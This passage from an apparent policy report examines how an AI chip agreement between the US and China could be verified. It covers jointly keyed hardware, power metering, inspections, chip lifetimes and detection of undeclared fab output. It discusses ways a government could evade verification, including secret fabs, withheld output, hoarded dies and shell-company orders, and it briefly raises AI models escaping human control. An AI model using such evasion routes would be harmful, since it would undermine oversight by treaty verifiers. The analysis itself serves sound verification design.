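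The joint keys would then control the new part but not the chip behind it. If the owner removed the part, the chip would work without the keys, so the server would also need a sealed enclosure. A network card also cannot monitor all the traffic between chips. Nvidia's larger systems connect 72 chips in one rack through separate internal links, so a rack cut off from its neighbours could still run substantial jobs.

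A network card that works for Nvidia servers would not suit every other system. Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, connects its TPUs through links built into the chips. Huawei connects hundreds of Ascend chips through its own links. Both would need different parts, and Huawei would have to disclose a good deal about its designs before anyone else could make the parts for its systems.

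China's nearly 2 million legally imported chips would fill about 250,000 servers at eight chips each. If a crew could refit 20 servers a day, an invented figure, 100 crews would finish in about four months. Designing a part that both sides trusted and making enough copies under joint supervision would take much longer than refitting the servers. So would persuading owners to shut down working machines. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that owners might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support.

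### Meters and inspected sites

Measurement from outside the machine avoids most of these problems, because an electricity meter works equally well on an H100 and an Ascend. It needs the owner's permission but nothing from the chip maker. However, it cannot stop anyone from using the chips. It shows roughly how heavily they are used in one building, and inspectors must infer the rest.

Large training runs are hard to overlook at a metered site. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or 150 kilowatts on average, according to a figure Ansari cites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw nearly a thousand times as much. But climate simulations and other scientific computing can also draw high, steady power, and Ansari found no published study measuring how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

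Network measurements help to separate the two. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software that combined power, traffic and processor data identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if violations were rare. Suppose inspectors monitored 1,000 jobs, 10 of which broke the rules, and the software was right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch nine or ten violations and wrongly flag about 50 legal jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The tests also used cooperative owners, and nobody has systematically tested the software on people disguising their work.

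Consolidation, which means moving chips into declared facilities, makes meters and inspections more useful. Inspectors could count the chips, read serial numbers, seal the servers and check that no new equipment had arrived. They would need cooperation from the owner and the host government, but not from Nvidia or Huawei. For the big cloud companies, much of this would mean opening existing data centres to inspectors. Smaller owners would have to find space and power elsewhere. A one-gigawatt site can run about 700,000 H100s. Chips in Chinese hands are equivalent to 1.78 million H100s, which would need about 2.5 gigawatts if they were all H100s. The actual figure would be higher because they include H20s, which use far more electricity for the same amount of training.

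Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use, which is fair for ordinary visits. But according to one auditing study that Ansari cites, inspections thorough enough to catch a government actively deceiving inspectors are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They would involve visits at short notice, continuous monitoring and taking sample chips apart.

Consolidation would also not stop overt breakout. If the host government expelled the inspectors, they could report it within hours but could not switch off the chips.

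### Switched off, bought back or destroyed

Verified power-off would slow that kind of breakout. The owner shuts down the chips, inspectors seal the racks, and a meter shows that they draw no power. Checking for a reading of zero is much easier than using power readings to tell AI training from weather forecasting. The method works on every make of chip and reveals almost nothing about the chip's design, which should make it easier for both governments to accept.

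The weakness of a sealed shutdown is that the owner can break the seals and turn the chips back on. Inspectors would know, but the chips might be running again within days. Inspectors could lengthen the delay by removing power supplies or network switches and storing them elsewhere. Owners would lose income during the shutdown, and their idle chips would lose value as newer ones came out, so many would press for compensation or an end to the shutdown.

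Destroying the chips is the only permanent solution. Inspectors would have to test them first, because otherwise an owner could hand in broken ones and keep those that worked. Governments could pay for the chips, which might persuade some owners to hand in chips they would otherwise never declare. But a generous price would encourage people to smuggle in more chips to sell.

The two sides would face very unequal costs. At the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, about $18,000–23,000 per H100e, buying all 1.78 million H100e in Chinese hands would cost $32–41 billion, and buying the 15.7 million that Epoch traced to US companies would cost about $280–360 billion. Used chips should be cheaper, but the US companies' chips would still cost about nine times as much in total. Washington would therefore prefer equal limits on what remains, while Beijing might ask for equal percentage cuts.

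### How ready these methods are

Ansari's review gives the fullest set of readiness ratings. It rates methods on four levels, adapted from engineers' technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a bare concept) to 9 (a proven working system). Some methods appear at two levels because a simple version is much more developed than a secure one.

| Rating | Readiness level | Methods |
|---|---|---|
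| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Physical inspection; coarse power monitoring; cloud companies' usage records; workload classification with cooperative owners; trade-data analysis; cloud access control; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Software location checks; chip registries; customer identity checks; attestation with existing security features; workload classification that resists disguise; external limits on cluster networks; controls on chip factories and equipment |
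| Requires research and development | 2–3 | On-chip metering; guarantee processors; proof of training; attestation that resists a state; secure reports on a chip's workload; hardware licences and off-switches; remote disablement |
| Speculative | 1 | Control of training runs by several parties' keys; on-chip network limits; political acceptance of remote disablement |

Ansari based the ratings on published work, without testing any hardware, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Joint control of training runs is in the bottom row because nobody has built a prototype. Checking two signatures is easy, but other problems remain unsolved, including how to manage the keys, what happens if one government does not answer, and how much delay the approvals would add. These problems would affect new chips as much as old ones.

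Most published time estimates are for new chips. In an earlier study that Ansari cites, Onni Aarne and colleagues expected leading chip firms to take 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and wide deployment to take another 4 years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

Petrie and Aarne's later estimate is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. This includes 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, which they call a rough estimate. Nvidia does not publish its schedules, but some sources say a major change takes it about three years. The other 2.7 to 3.9 years is how long newer chips take to displace an older generation from leading AI development, based on Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's installed capacity. This stage would take longer if chip sales slowed, as they might under a deal that limited computing. The total is similar to the earlier estimate,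 but Aarne worked on both, so they are not independent.

Retrofits would avoid the wait for new chips to replace old ones. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne set large-scale deployment by 2027 as a design target, not a forecast. A year later Ansari still classed guarantee processors as having no working prototype. If a trusted part existed and inspectors knew where the chips were, a reasonable guess is that making and fitting the part would take one to two years. Otherwise, finding the chips and developing the part would come first, and negotiators should not count on retrofits in a deal's early years.

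Location checks could come sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of export checks that governments could introduce in about a year, and the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act also sets a deadline of about a year.

### Which chips the keys could reach

Unfinished hardware is the best candidate for real joint keys. Huawei's stockpiled dies are not yet on circuit boards, so once a trusted design existed, a supervised factory could add a guarantee processor and enclosure during assembly. Some of Nvidia's inventory might also qualify, but finished boards would need a retrofit.

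Most of the 15.7 million H100e that Epoch traced to US companies could come under partial control. Their owners are few and well known, and many of the chips have the security features that licensing firmware needs. But Nvidia and Google would still hold the most important keys, and both must obey US law. China would therefore have good reason to treat these chips as declared but ungoverned until engineers fitted the servers with jointly keyed parts.

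The same reasoning applies in reverse to Huawei's 700,000 H100e. China's 400,000 H100e of officially sold Nvidia chips are closer to joint control than anything else in the existing stock, because Washington has influence over their firmware and Beijing has the hardware. However, Beijing would probably regard this as American control and prefer to switch the chips off.

For the first several years, inspectors would have to monitor most declared chips or keep them switched off. They could do the same with smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates at about 660,000 H100e, but only after the owners declared them or someone found them.

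## How long ungoverned chips stay useful

Chips outside both key control and inspection will eventually stop working, but probably too slowly to save a deal. Most AI chips seem able to run for at least seven or eight years, and better algorithms let the surviving chips do more each year. The old stock would soon be a tiny share of all chips if the deal let the number of governed chips multiply, but it would remain a large share for many years if the deal froze chip production.

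An AI chip has three lifetimes. Its physical life ends when it fails. Its economic life ends when the owner could earn more by giving its power and floor space to a newer chip. Its strategic life ends when it can no longer help anyone threaten the deal. Most public debate about how long AI chips last is about their economic life, which matters least to a government planning to break the deal.

### How often chips fail

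Some of the best data on how often recent chips need replacing come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta's operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days. Zeoli (2026) calculates in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that this is 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year.

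The H100 figure rests on only two replacements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips were also busy only 41–51% of the time on average, and a cluster that trained models around the clock would work its chips harder. H100s may also age worse than A100s, because they had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often. Both chips can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, but the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as the A100 and no more spare rows. Cui and colleagues recorded eight failed repairs of this kind on the H100s and none on the A100s.

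A much higher figure, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips and memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days, or about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. But Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions, not dead chips, and that most memory errors clear after a repair and a restart.

Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, had a worse record. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, studied 19,319 accelerators installed in it before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed, many after about three and a half years. Operators appear to have removed many others while they still worked, so the share that would have failed in seven years is probably higher. Earlier research traced both main types of failure to bad resistors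 on the circuit boards, so Titan's record may reflect a manufacturing defect more than normal aging. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that chips at the top of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom.

These rates are easier to compare as half-lives. If a constant share *f* of the surviving chips fails each year, half of them will have failed after

*h* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *f*) years.

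| Evidence | Yearly loss | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| A100s on Delta | 0.36% | 190 years |
| H100s on Delta | 0.82% | 84 years |
| Titan's older chips | about 3.5% | about 20 years |
| Llama 3, if every stoppage had killed a chip | 9% | 7 years |
| Loss needed for a five-year half-life | 13% | 5 years |

An H100 is unlikely to last 84 years, because failure rates rise as parts wear out. Few modern AI chips are old enough to show when that happens. The table is more useful for testing pessimistic assumptions. For example, chips with a half-life of five years would have to fail faster than even the misread Llama figure implies.

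Experience with chips already in service also suggests that they last a long time. Google Cloud retired its last P100s in September 2026, about nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. Both companies' chips still worked, according to Zeoli. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had eight-year-old TPUs fully in use, and Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. Google and Amazon both benefit if their hardware looks durable, but customers can still rent A100s, which supports Amazon's account.

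### Why accountants and governments disagree about old chips

Companies care how long chips last because they spread a chip's cost over its expected life, so a longer expected life means a smaller expense and a higher reported profit each year. The big cloud companies generally assume about six years. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, thinks this is too long. He estimates that the largest companies will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*).

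Burry puts the realistic life of AI chips at two or three years, and the analyst Gil Luria says they lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years (Gulf News, *AI's $400-billion problem*). The investment firm Research Affiliates thinks the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years (Tully 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

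BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* quotes an anonymous Google architect who estimated that heavily used chips physically last one to three years. Zeoli traces the claim to a single post from 2024, and the service records of old TPUs, V100s and A100s contradict it.

A chip can lose most of its value and still be worth running. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. By September 2026 the going rate was $1.02 to $1.58, but power and space cost only about $0.40 an hour, so Zeoli estimates that a six-year-old A100 still earns about three times what it costs to run. Prices can also rise. One-year contracts for H100s fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026 as demand exceeded supply.

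A government preparing to break out does not need to make a profit. At Zeoli's $0.40 an hour per chip, 100,000 H100s would cost about $350 million a year to run. A company might scrap them if newer chips could earn more in the same building, but a government that could not get newer chips without alerting its rival would keep them. It could ignore the price of electricity but not how much it used, because heavy power use makes a site easier to find.

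Old chips also keep more of their value in China, where new ones are scarce. ChinaTalk assumed a three-year life when it compared the cost of AI in the two countries. But in a footnote quoted in the research notes *GPU Useful Life*, it acknowledged that three years may simply be when upgrading becomes worthwhile. If a deal cut the supply of new chips, that point would come later.

### Spares, storage and dismantled servers

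The owner of a secret cluster cannot send broken chips back to Nvidia and so has to keep spares. Cui and colleagues projected that a large system would need about 5% extra capacity to keep its jobs running 99.9% of the time. The need could be much greater over a longer period. The operators of the Titan supercomputer, for example, used more than 30,000 accelerators in about 19,200 slots over seven years.

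The share of servers with every chip working falls faster than the share of chips that work. If chips failed at Titan's rate of 3.5% a year, 84% of them would still work after five years, but only 24% of eight-chip servers would have all eight working. Technicians could restore most of the incomplete servers by moving working chips into them from the rest. An estimate that wrote off every incomplete server would therefore badly understate what a determined owner had left.

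There is little evidence on how long AI chips last in storage. A chip that is switched off avoids most of the heat and electrical stress that wear it out, so a reserve in a dry warehouse should last longer than a working cluster. But connectors, cooling parts and batteries still age, and the owner could not be confident that the reserve worked without testing some of it. If a deal had chips switched off under inspectors' supervision, that would preserve them too, and after five years most of them could be in better condition than if they had been running.

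Legitimate owners also need to account for the chips they retire. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026), Linda Li of the electronics reuse company Re-Teck argues that companies should plan a chip's next use before they first install it. This matters for a key-sharing deal because a chip may be very valuable to a smuggler even after it no longer justifies the floor space it takes up at a cloud company.

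### How fast the old stock shrinks

A simple model shows what these lifetimes do to a deal. If *S*₀ is the ungoverned stock at the start and *h* its half-life, the stock surviving after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀ · 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If *G*(*t*) is the governed stock, the ungoverned share of all working chips is

*S*(*t*) / (*S*(*t*) + *G*(*t*)).

The table below assumes a chip half-life of five years, which favors the deal because real chips probably last longer. It also optimistically assumes that half the stock is governed on the first day. In the growth case, the governed stock then grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth in chip sales. In the freeze case, factories make only enough governed chips to replace those that fail.

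| Years | Ungoverned stock left | Ungoverned share, fast growth | Ungoverned share, freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 87% | 26% | 47% |
| 2 | 76% | 11% | 43% |
| 3 | 66% | 4% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.5% | 33% |

Under fast growth, the ungoverned share falls almost entirely because new governed chips are added. Even if chips had a half-life of 20 years instead of five, the share would still be below 1% after five years. In the freeze, the longer half-life would leave it at 46% instead of 33%. If the freeze banned replacements too, both stocks would shrink together and the share would stay at 50% however quickly chips failed.

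The growth case applies only once factories can make governed chips. Petrie and Aarne expect the redesign to take one to four years once a manufacturer begins. If ordinary production continued at the same growth rate for two years, the ungoverned stock would be about six times as large before the first governed chip arrived. Negotiators could pause production until the new design was ready, but chip companies and their customers would strongly oppose a pause.

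The worldwide share of ungoverned chips can also understate the danger from one country. If 0.5% of the world's chips were ungoverned and one government held all of them, it might still have enough for a prohibited training run.

### What better algorithms do to old chips

The model so far counts hardware, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, the capability of the surviving stock, measured in today's chips, is

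*C*(*t*) = *S*₀ · 2^(−*t*/*h*) · *a*^*t*.

Suppose that efficiency triples every year and half the chips fail every five years. After two years, 76% of the chips survive and each does nine times as much, so the stock can do 0.76 × 9, or about 6.8, times as much as it could originally. China's estimated 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips would have shrunk to 500,000, but could do the work of 4.5 million at the original efficiency.

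Both inputs are illustrative. The half-life is probably too short, and the tripling is an assumption about training that recent price data support only indirectly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis that found the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this, since hardware costs fell by about 30% a year. But these are prices for using finished models, and competition between sellers also lowers them. They are better evidence that old chips could run more copies of a capable model than that they could train a new one more cheaply.

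Old chips would also miss some of the gains. Many recent methods save time by storing numbers in very few bits, but the A100 has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Nvidia stopped supporting the V100 in new versions of its main programming software in August 2025. A government could maintain the older software itself, but its engineers would have to adapt each new method.

Even so, progress would have to slow a great deal before the old stock lost capability. The stock weakens only if *a* is below 2^(1/*h*). With a five-year half-life that means less than 15% improvement a year, and with a 20-year half-life less than 3.5%. A deal that restricted research as well as chips might get there:

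| Yearly gain in efficiency | Capability of old stock after 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 6.8 times | about 120 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 3.8 times |
| 10% | 0.92 times | 0.81 times |
| None | 0.76 times | 0.50 times |

At 10% a year, the stock would take 16 years to lose half its capability, which is slow but would give inspectors time to search. It is unknown how far a research ban could reduce the rate, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question for future work. A ban would not erase methods already published, and a government willing to hide chips would probably be willing to hide researchers too. Its hidden cluster might then benefit from research that the side obeying the ban had given up.

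### Whether old chips stop mattering

Aarne and Petrie think governments can live with this kind of progress. A better algorithm usually also helps whoever has the most chips train a better model, so those with more computing power should stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. On this view, a deal has to govern the frontier as it advances, but it doesn't have to keep every fixed level of capability out of reach forever.

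The model supports the first part of that argument. If new algorithms improve both sides' chips equally, *a* cancels out of the comparison and only the ungoverned share matters. Under fast growth, that share falls below 1% in five years.

Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last time a developer used it for one of the ten largest models at the time. For five designs from the V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. On that pattern, developers would stop using the H100, released in 2022, for the largest models about now. But they abandoned the earlier chips because they could buy better ones. If a deal stopped the production of better chips, the H100 could remain a frontier chip until it failed.

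Koopmanschap and Barten consider a fixed danger, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon or escape human control. A larger governed stock does not make that model harder to train, and each improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips needed to train it. If a dangerous training run needed 100,000 H100e today and efficiency tripled every year, the same result would need about 11,000 after two years and 400 after five. More governments and companies could then afford enough chips to break the rules, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites.

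A limit written in FLOP has the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties whose absolute limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within two years to keep blocking the same capability. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to revise their thresholds. But each reduction would bring more legitimate work under control, and both countries would have to agree to it.

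Which view is right depends on the deal. Aarne and Petrie's argument fits a deal that lets both countries keep building governed chips and training stronger models under shared safety rules. It holds only if the compliant country could use its larger stock of chips in a crisis, which jointly held keys might prevent, and if stronger models can defend against weaker ones. A lead in computing power would help little if the danger were a single model that nobody could control.

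Koopmanschap and Barten's argument fits a ban on any model above a fixed level of danger, especially if the ban also stops chip production. The old chips would then remain a large share of the total while their capability grew. This is a problem for shared keys, which make the most sense under this kind of ban. Negotiators could not count on old chips becoming harmless, so they would have to find most of them early or slow research enough to leave time for the search.

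## Checking for undeclared production

Finding old chips would achieve little if either government could secretly make new ones. New production should be easier to watch, because every advanced chip starts in one of a few very large factories, while a finished chip can be anywhere. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes new chips as much easier to track than those already sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of trying to find secret data centres later.

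A government could get undeclared chips by running a secret fab (a chip factory), taking extra output from a declared fab, assembling parts it had hoarded before the deal, or ordering chips from a third country under a false name. Building a new secret fab is probably the hardest of these to hide.

### How an AI chip is made

A fab starts with wafers, which are discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines print the chip's circuits on them layer by layer, using light and masks, which are plates that carry the design. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which prints coarser lines. To make the finest layers with DUV, the fab has to expose them several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

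The fab's customer receives logic dies. Memory makers stack thin memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Testers reject the faulty packages, and server makers build the good ones into machines.

| Stage | Who can do it | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | EUV: only ASML (Netherlands). Advanced DUV: ASML and Nikon (Japan) | Machines, by serial number, and wafers exposed |
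| Logic wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) makes about 90% of the most advanced chips; Samsung and Intel can also make them. In China, SMIC and fabs linked to Huawei make older generations | Wafers in and out, and sets of masks |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US); CXMT and XMC (China) are starting | Memory wafers and finished stacks |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC; JCET, Tongfu and Huatian in China | Dies and stacks in, packages and rejects out |
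| Testing and server assembly | Many contractors in Asia and North America | Finished chips, by identity number |

The last stage of production is the least useful place to start monitoring, because so many companies can carry out that stage. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would start monitoring when factories make the logic and memory chips, and continue until the finished AI chips are in a declared data centre. It would require any plant that inspectors could not monitor to stop making AI chips.

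### Could China run a secret fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten assert that nobody can currently make frontier AI chips in secret, because the fabs required are too large and complex to build covertly. They offer no evidence of their own, but the claim is almost certainly true of the best chips, which require EUV machines that export controls keep out of China. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that SMIC would stay at 7 nanometres, or perhaps a flawed 5-nanometre process, for many years. (The numbers label generations of manufacturing, and smaller ones are newer.) In 2026 Epoch AI similarly predicted that SMIC would get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade.

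A cheater could use less advanced chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 950, which performs about half as many operations per second as an H100. SMIC makes the 950's logic dies without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In December 2025, McGuire thought SMIC might have made few or none of Huawei's earlier Ascend chips. There has been less reason for that doubt since one version of the 950 went into mass production in early 2026.

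A rough calculation shows how small a useful secret fab could be. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that work is

*Y* = e^(−*DA*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 1.37 cm² phone chip with a 70% yield, which implies a *D* of 0.26. The same defect rate would give a 35% yield for the 4 cm² dies in an Ascend 950. About 140 of those fit on a wafer, so about 50 would work. Each chip needs two, and Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of Ascend packages fail. One wafer would therefore produce about 20 chips, or 10 H100e.

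At that rate, a fab processing 1,000 wafers a month would make about 120,000 H100e a year. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and newer chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so this fab would have less than 2% of SMIC's capacity. Its yield would probably be worse than SMIC's at first, but even at half SMIC's yield, its output would be a serious problem for a deal.

China may already have the equipment for undeclared chip production. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that it could still import an ASML deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips. Chinese companies also stockpile tools before new controls take effect, which is easier because Japan and the Netherlands often follow US controls six months late or not at all. Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

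The same evidence shows that a big expansion is hard to hide. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues traced its network of shell companies and new clean rooms without the right to inspect them. A much smaller plant would leave fewer traces, although it would still need hundreds of specialised tools, very pure water, steady power and experienced engineers. Nobody knows how many such plants, if any, outside analysts have missed.

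Koopmanschap and Barten's claim is therefore too strong for the older-generation chips that China can already make. A new fab usually takes years to build and bring to a decent yield, which gives the other side time to notice it. Beijing could more plausibly leave an existing production line off its declaration.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret fabs would become more feasible if violations required fewer or simpler chips. But they argue that a fab would still be easier to find than a hidden data centre large enough to break the rules, so the search for data centres would fail first. They are probably right that a fab is easier to find, but missing one would also do more damage. The fab in the calculation above would add 10,000 H100e every month, and finding a single cluster would not stop production.

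### How far memory limits a secret fab

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the strongest check on secret Chinese production. The fab's owner would need memory for about 240,000 chips to turn 120,000 H100e of logic into the better version of the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about that many in 2026 with all the HBM it gets from Chinese suppliers. Diverting so much memory would cause an obvious shortfall in declared production.

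This check will weaken as China makes more memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM could support about 1 million H100e of Huawei chips in 2028. Under deliberately optimistic assumptions, the figure reaches 12–18 million in 2030. If 5% of each year's memory went missing, that would be enough for about 6,000 H100e in 2026, 50,000 in 2028 and 600,000–900,000 in 2030.

Huawei can also use slower memory than HBM, as it probably does in the cheaper version of the Ascend 950. That version has the same logic dies as the more expensive one but less than half the memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for training leading models with modern reinforcement learning methods, or for running them at large scale. But an inspector who counted only HBM would miss these chips. Scher and colleagues suggest recognising AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM, and that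 test would need to be revised to include them.

### Extra output from a declared fab

A government with a declared chip industry may not need a secret fab at all. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026. If Beijing declared that output but kept some of it back, the hidden stock would grow as follows:

| Share kept back | Hidden chips per year (H100e) | Time to collect 100,000 H100e |
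|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,800 | 11 years |
| 5% | 44,000 | 2.3 years |
| 10% | 88,000 | 1.1 years |

Inspectors in China could tolerate a 1% error in their production estimates much more easily than a 10% error. Beijing would want far greater precision in checks on American production, since 1% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to 230,000 H100s.

Inspectors would have to account for every advanced wafer a fab makes and check which masks it used on each one, rather than just count the wafers it labels as AI chips. SMIC makes phone processors on the same production lines as AI chips, and Patel and colleagues found that Ascend dies take up a fairly small share of its capacity. These checks would expose the business of customers who have nothing to do with AI.

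However, a full count would make it much harder for a factory to hide good chips by understating its yield. The design fixes the number of dies on each wafer, whether they work or not. Inspectors can therefore use the balance

dies printed = dies shipped + dies in stock + dies scrapped + dies missing.

This calculation does not use the yield. The fab would have to keep its scrap until inspectors had counted it and tested a sample to confirm that the dies were faulty. The same method works for memory stacks and finished packages.

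### Parts hoarded before the deal

Inspectors can't apply that balance to parts made before they arrived. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the 13 million that China obtained in total. A treaty would take far longer than a month to negotiate, so both governments would have plenty of time to stockpile.

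Most of that stockpile is probably gone. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, then subtracts what Huawei needed for its chips in late 2024 and 2025. By this estimate, Huawei had enough left at the start of 2026 for 280,000 Ascend 910C chips, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the remainder during the year.

But this estimate depends on how often packaging fails. If Huawei lost 10% of its packages instead of the 20% that Epoch AI assumes, it would have about 840,000 more stacks left, enough for about 95,000 more 910Cs, or some 73,000 H100e on paper. Unless Huawei kept its failed packages, inspectors would have no good way to tell which failure rate was right.

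Hoarded parts would also shorten breakout time. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend chip. A government that had stockpiled finished dies and memory could skip most of that wait, and packaging plants are much less scarce in China than advanced fabs. So inspectors should seal any loose dies and memory stacks that the two sides declare, or have them destroyed.

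### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

The best-documented case of secret supply took place at TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer. US export controls barred TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC that turned out to be Ascend dies and ended up with Huawei.

The diversion came to light in October 2024, after the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported.

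Estimates of how many Ascend dies TSMC made still differ. Government officials told CSIS that it had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. The difference of 900,000 dies is enough for 450,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use two each.

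The dates are also uncertain. McGuire says TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024, which would mean the diversion went unnoticed for 10 to 21 months. Epoch AI describes a purchase of about $500 million of wafers in 2024, which would mean it went unnoticed for at most 10 months.

Treaty inspectors might have caught the order sooner. The chip Sophgo ordered closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC itself had made, so inspectors comparing new masks with known AI chip designs would have had a good chance of spotting the match. The order was also large, filling at least 36,000 wafers at about 80 dies per wafer.

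In another respect, the case makes detection look too easy. TechInsights could examine the chip because Huawei was selling it. A government building a secret cluster would keep its chips off the market, so no outside laboratory would get one to take apart.

The route through third countries may still be open. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get networking chips and server processors from TSMC. This is only their inference, but it shows why a deal would need inspectors in Taiwan as well as in China and the United States.

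Taiwan's disputed status complicates inspections of its chip fabs, though nuclear inspectors have worked around the same problem. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips. China would need access to Taiwanese fabs too, because they make most American AI chips.

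### Inspectors inside the factories

Aarne and Petrie propose registers of fabs and machines. Inspectors could use these on random visits to check that each machine was still on its registered production line and that the fab was not making unregistered AI chips. Sales records from ASML and other foreign suppliers would provide a starting list that China could not edit. These records would not cover machines made in China, and they might show the wrong location for machines that a buyer had resold.

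*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for new fab construction and limiting the supply of chipmaking machines and silicon wafers. It also suggests using satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that a fab has shut down. A shutdown is the easiest measure to verify, but in China it would also stop the production of phone chips.

Fabs that stayed open would need inspectors on site all the time. There are plenty of precedents for this. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and one representative from each major bloc at every plant that helps make governed chips. Any other fab that could produce AI chips would need similar supervision.

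Monitoring factory gates would not be enough, because one person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which would make about 250 H100e at the yields above. Missiles are larger, so under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors outside certain missile plants could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Even for missiles, the United States and Russia dropped continuous gate monitoring from their 2010 New START treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful, according to Baker.

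Inspectors would therefore have to follow wafers and dies through the plant, and both governments would worry about spying. Baker notes that the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections for that reason in the arms talks of the early 1970s. Chip companies guard their manufacturing methods closely, and China would be admitting inspectors from a country that has spent years trying to hold back China's chip industry.

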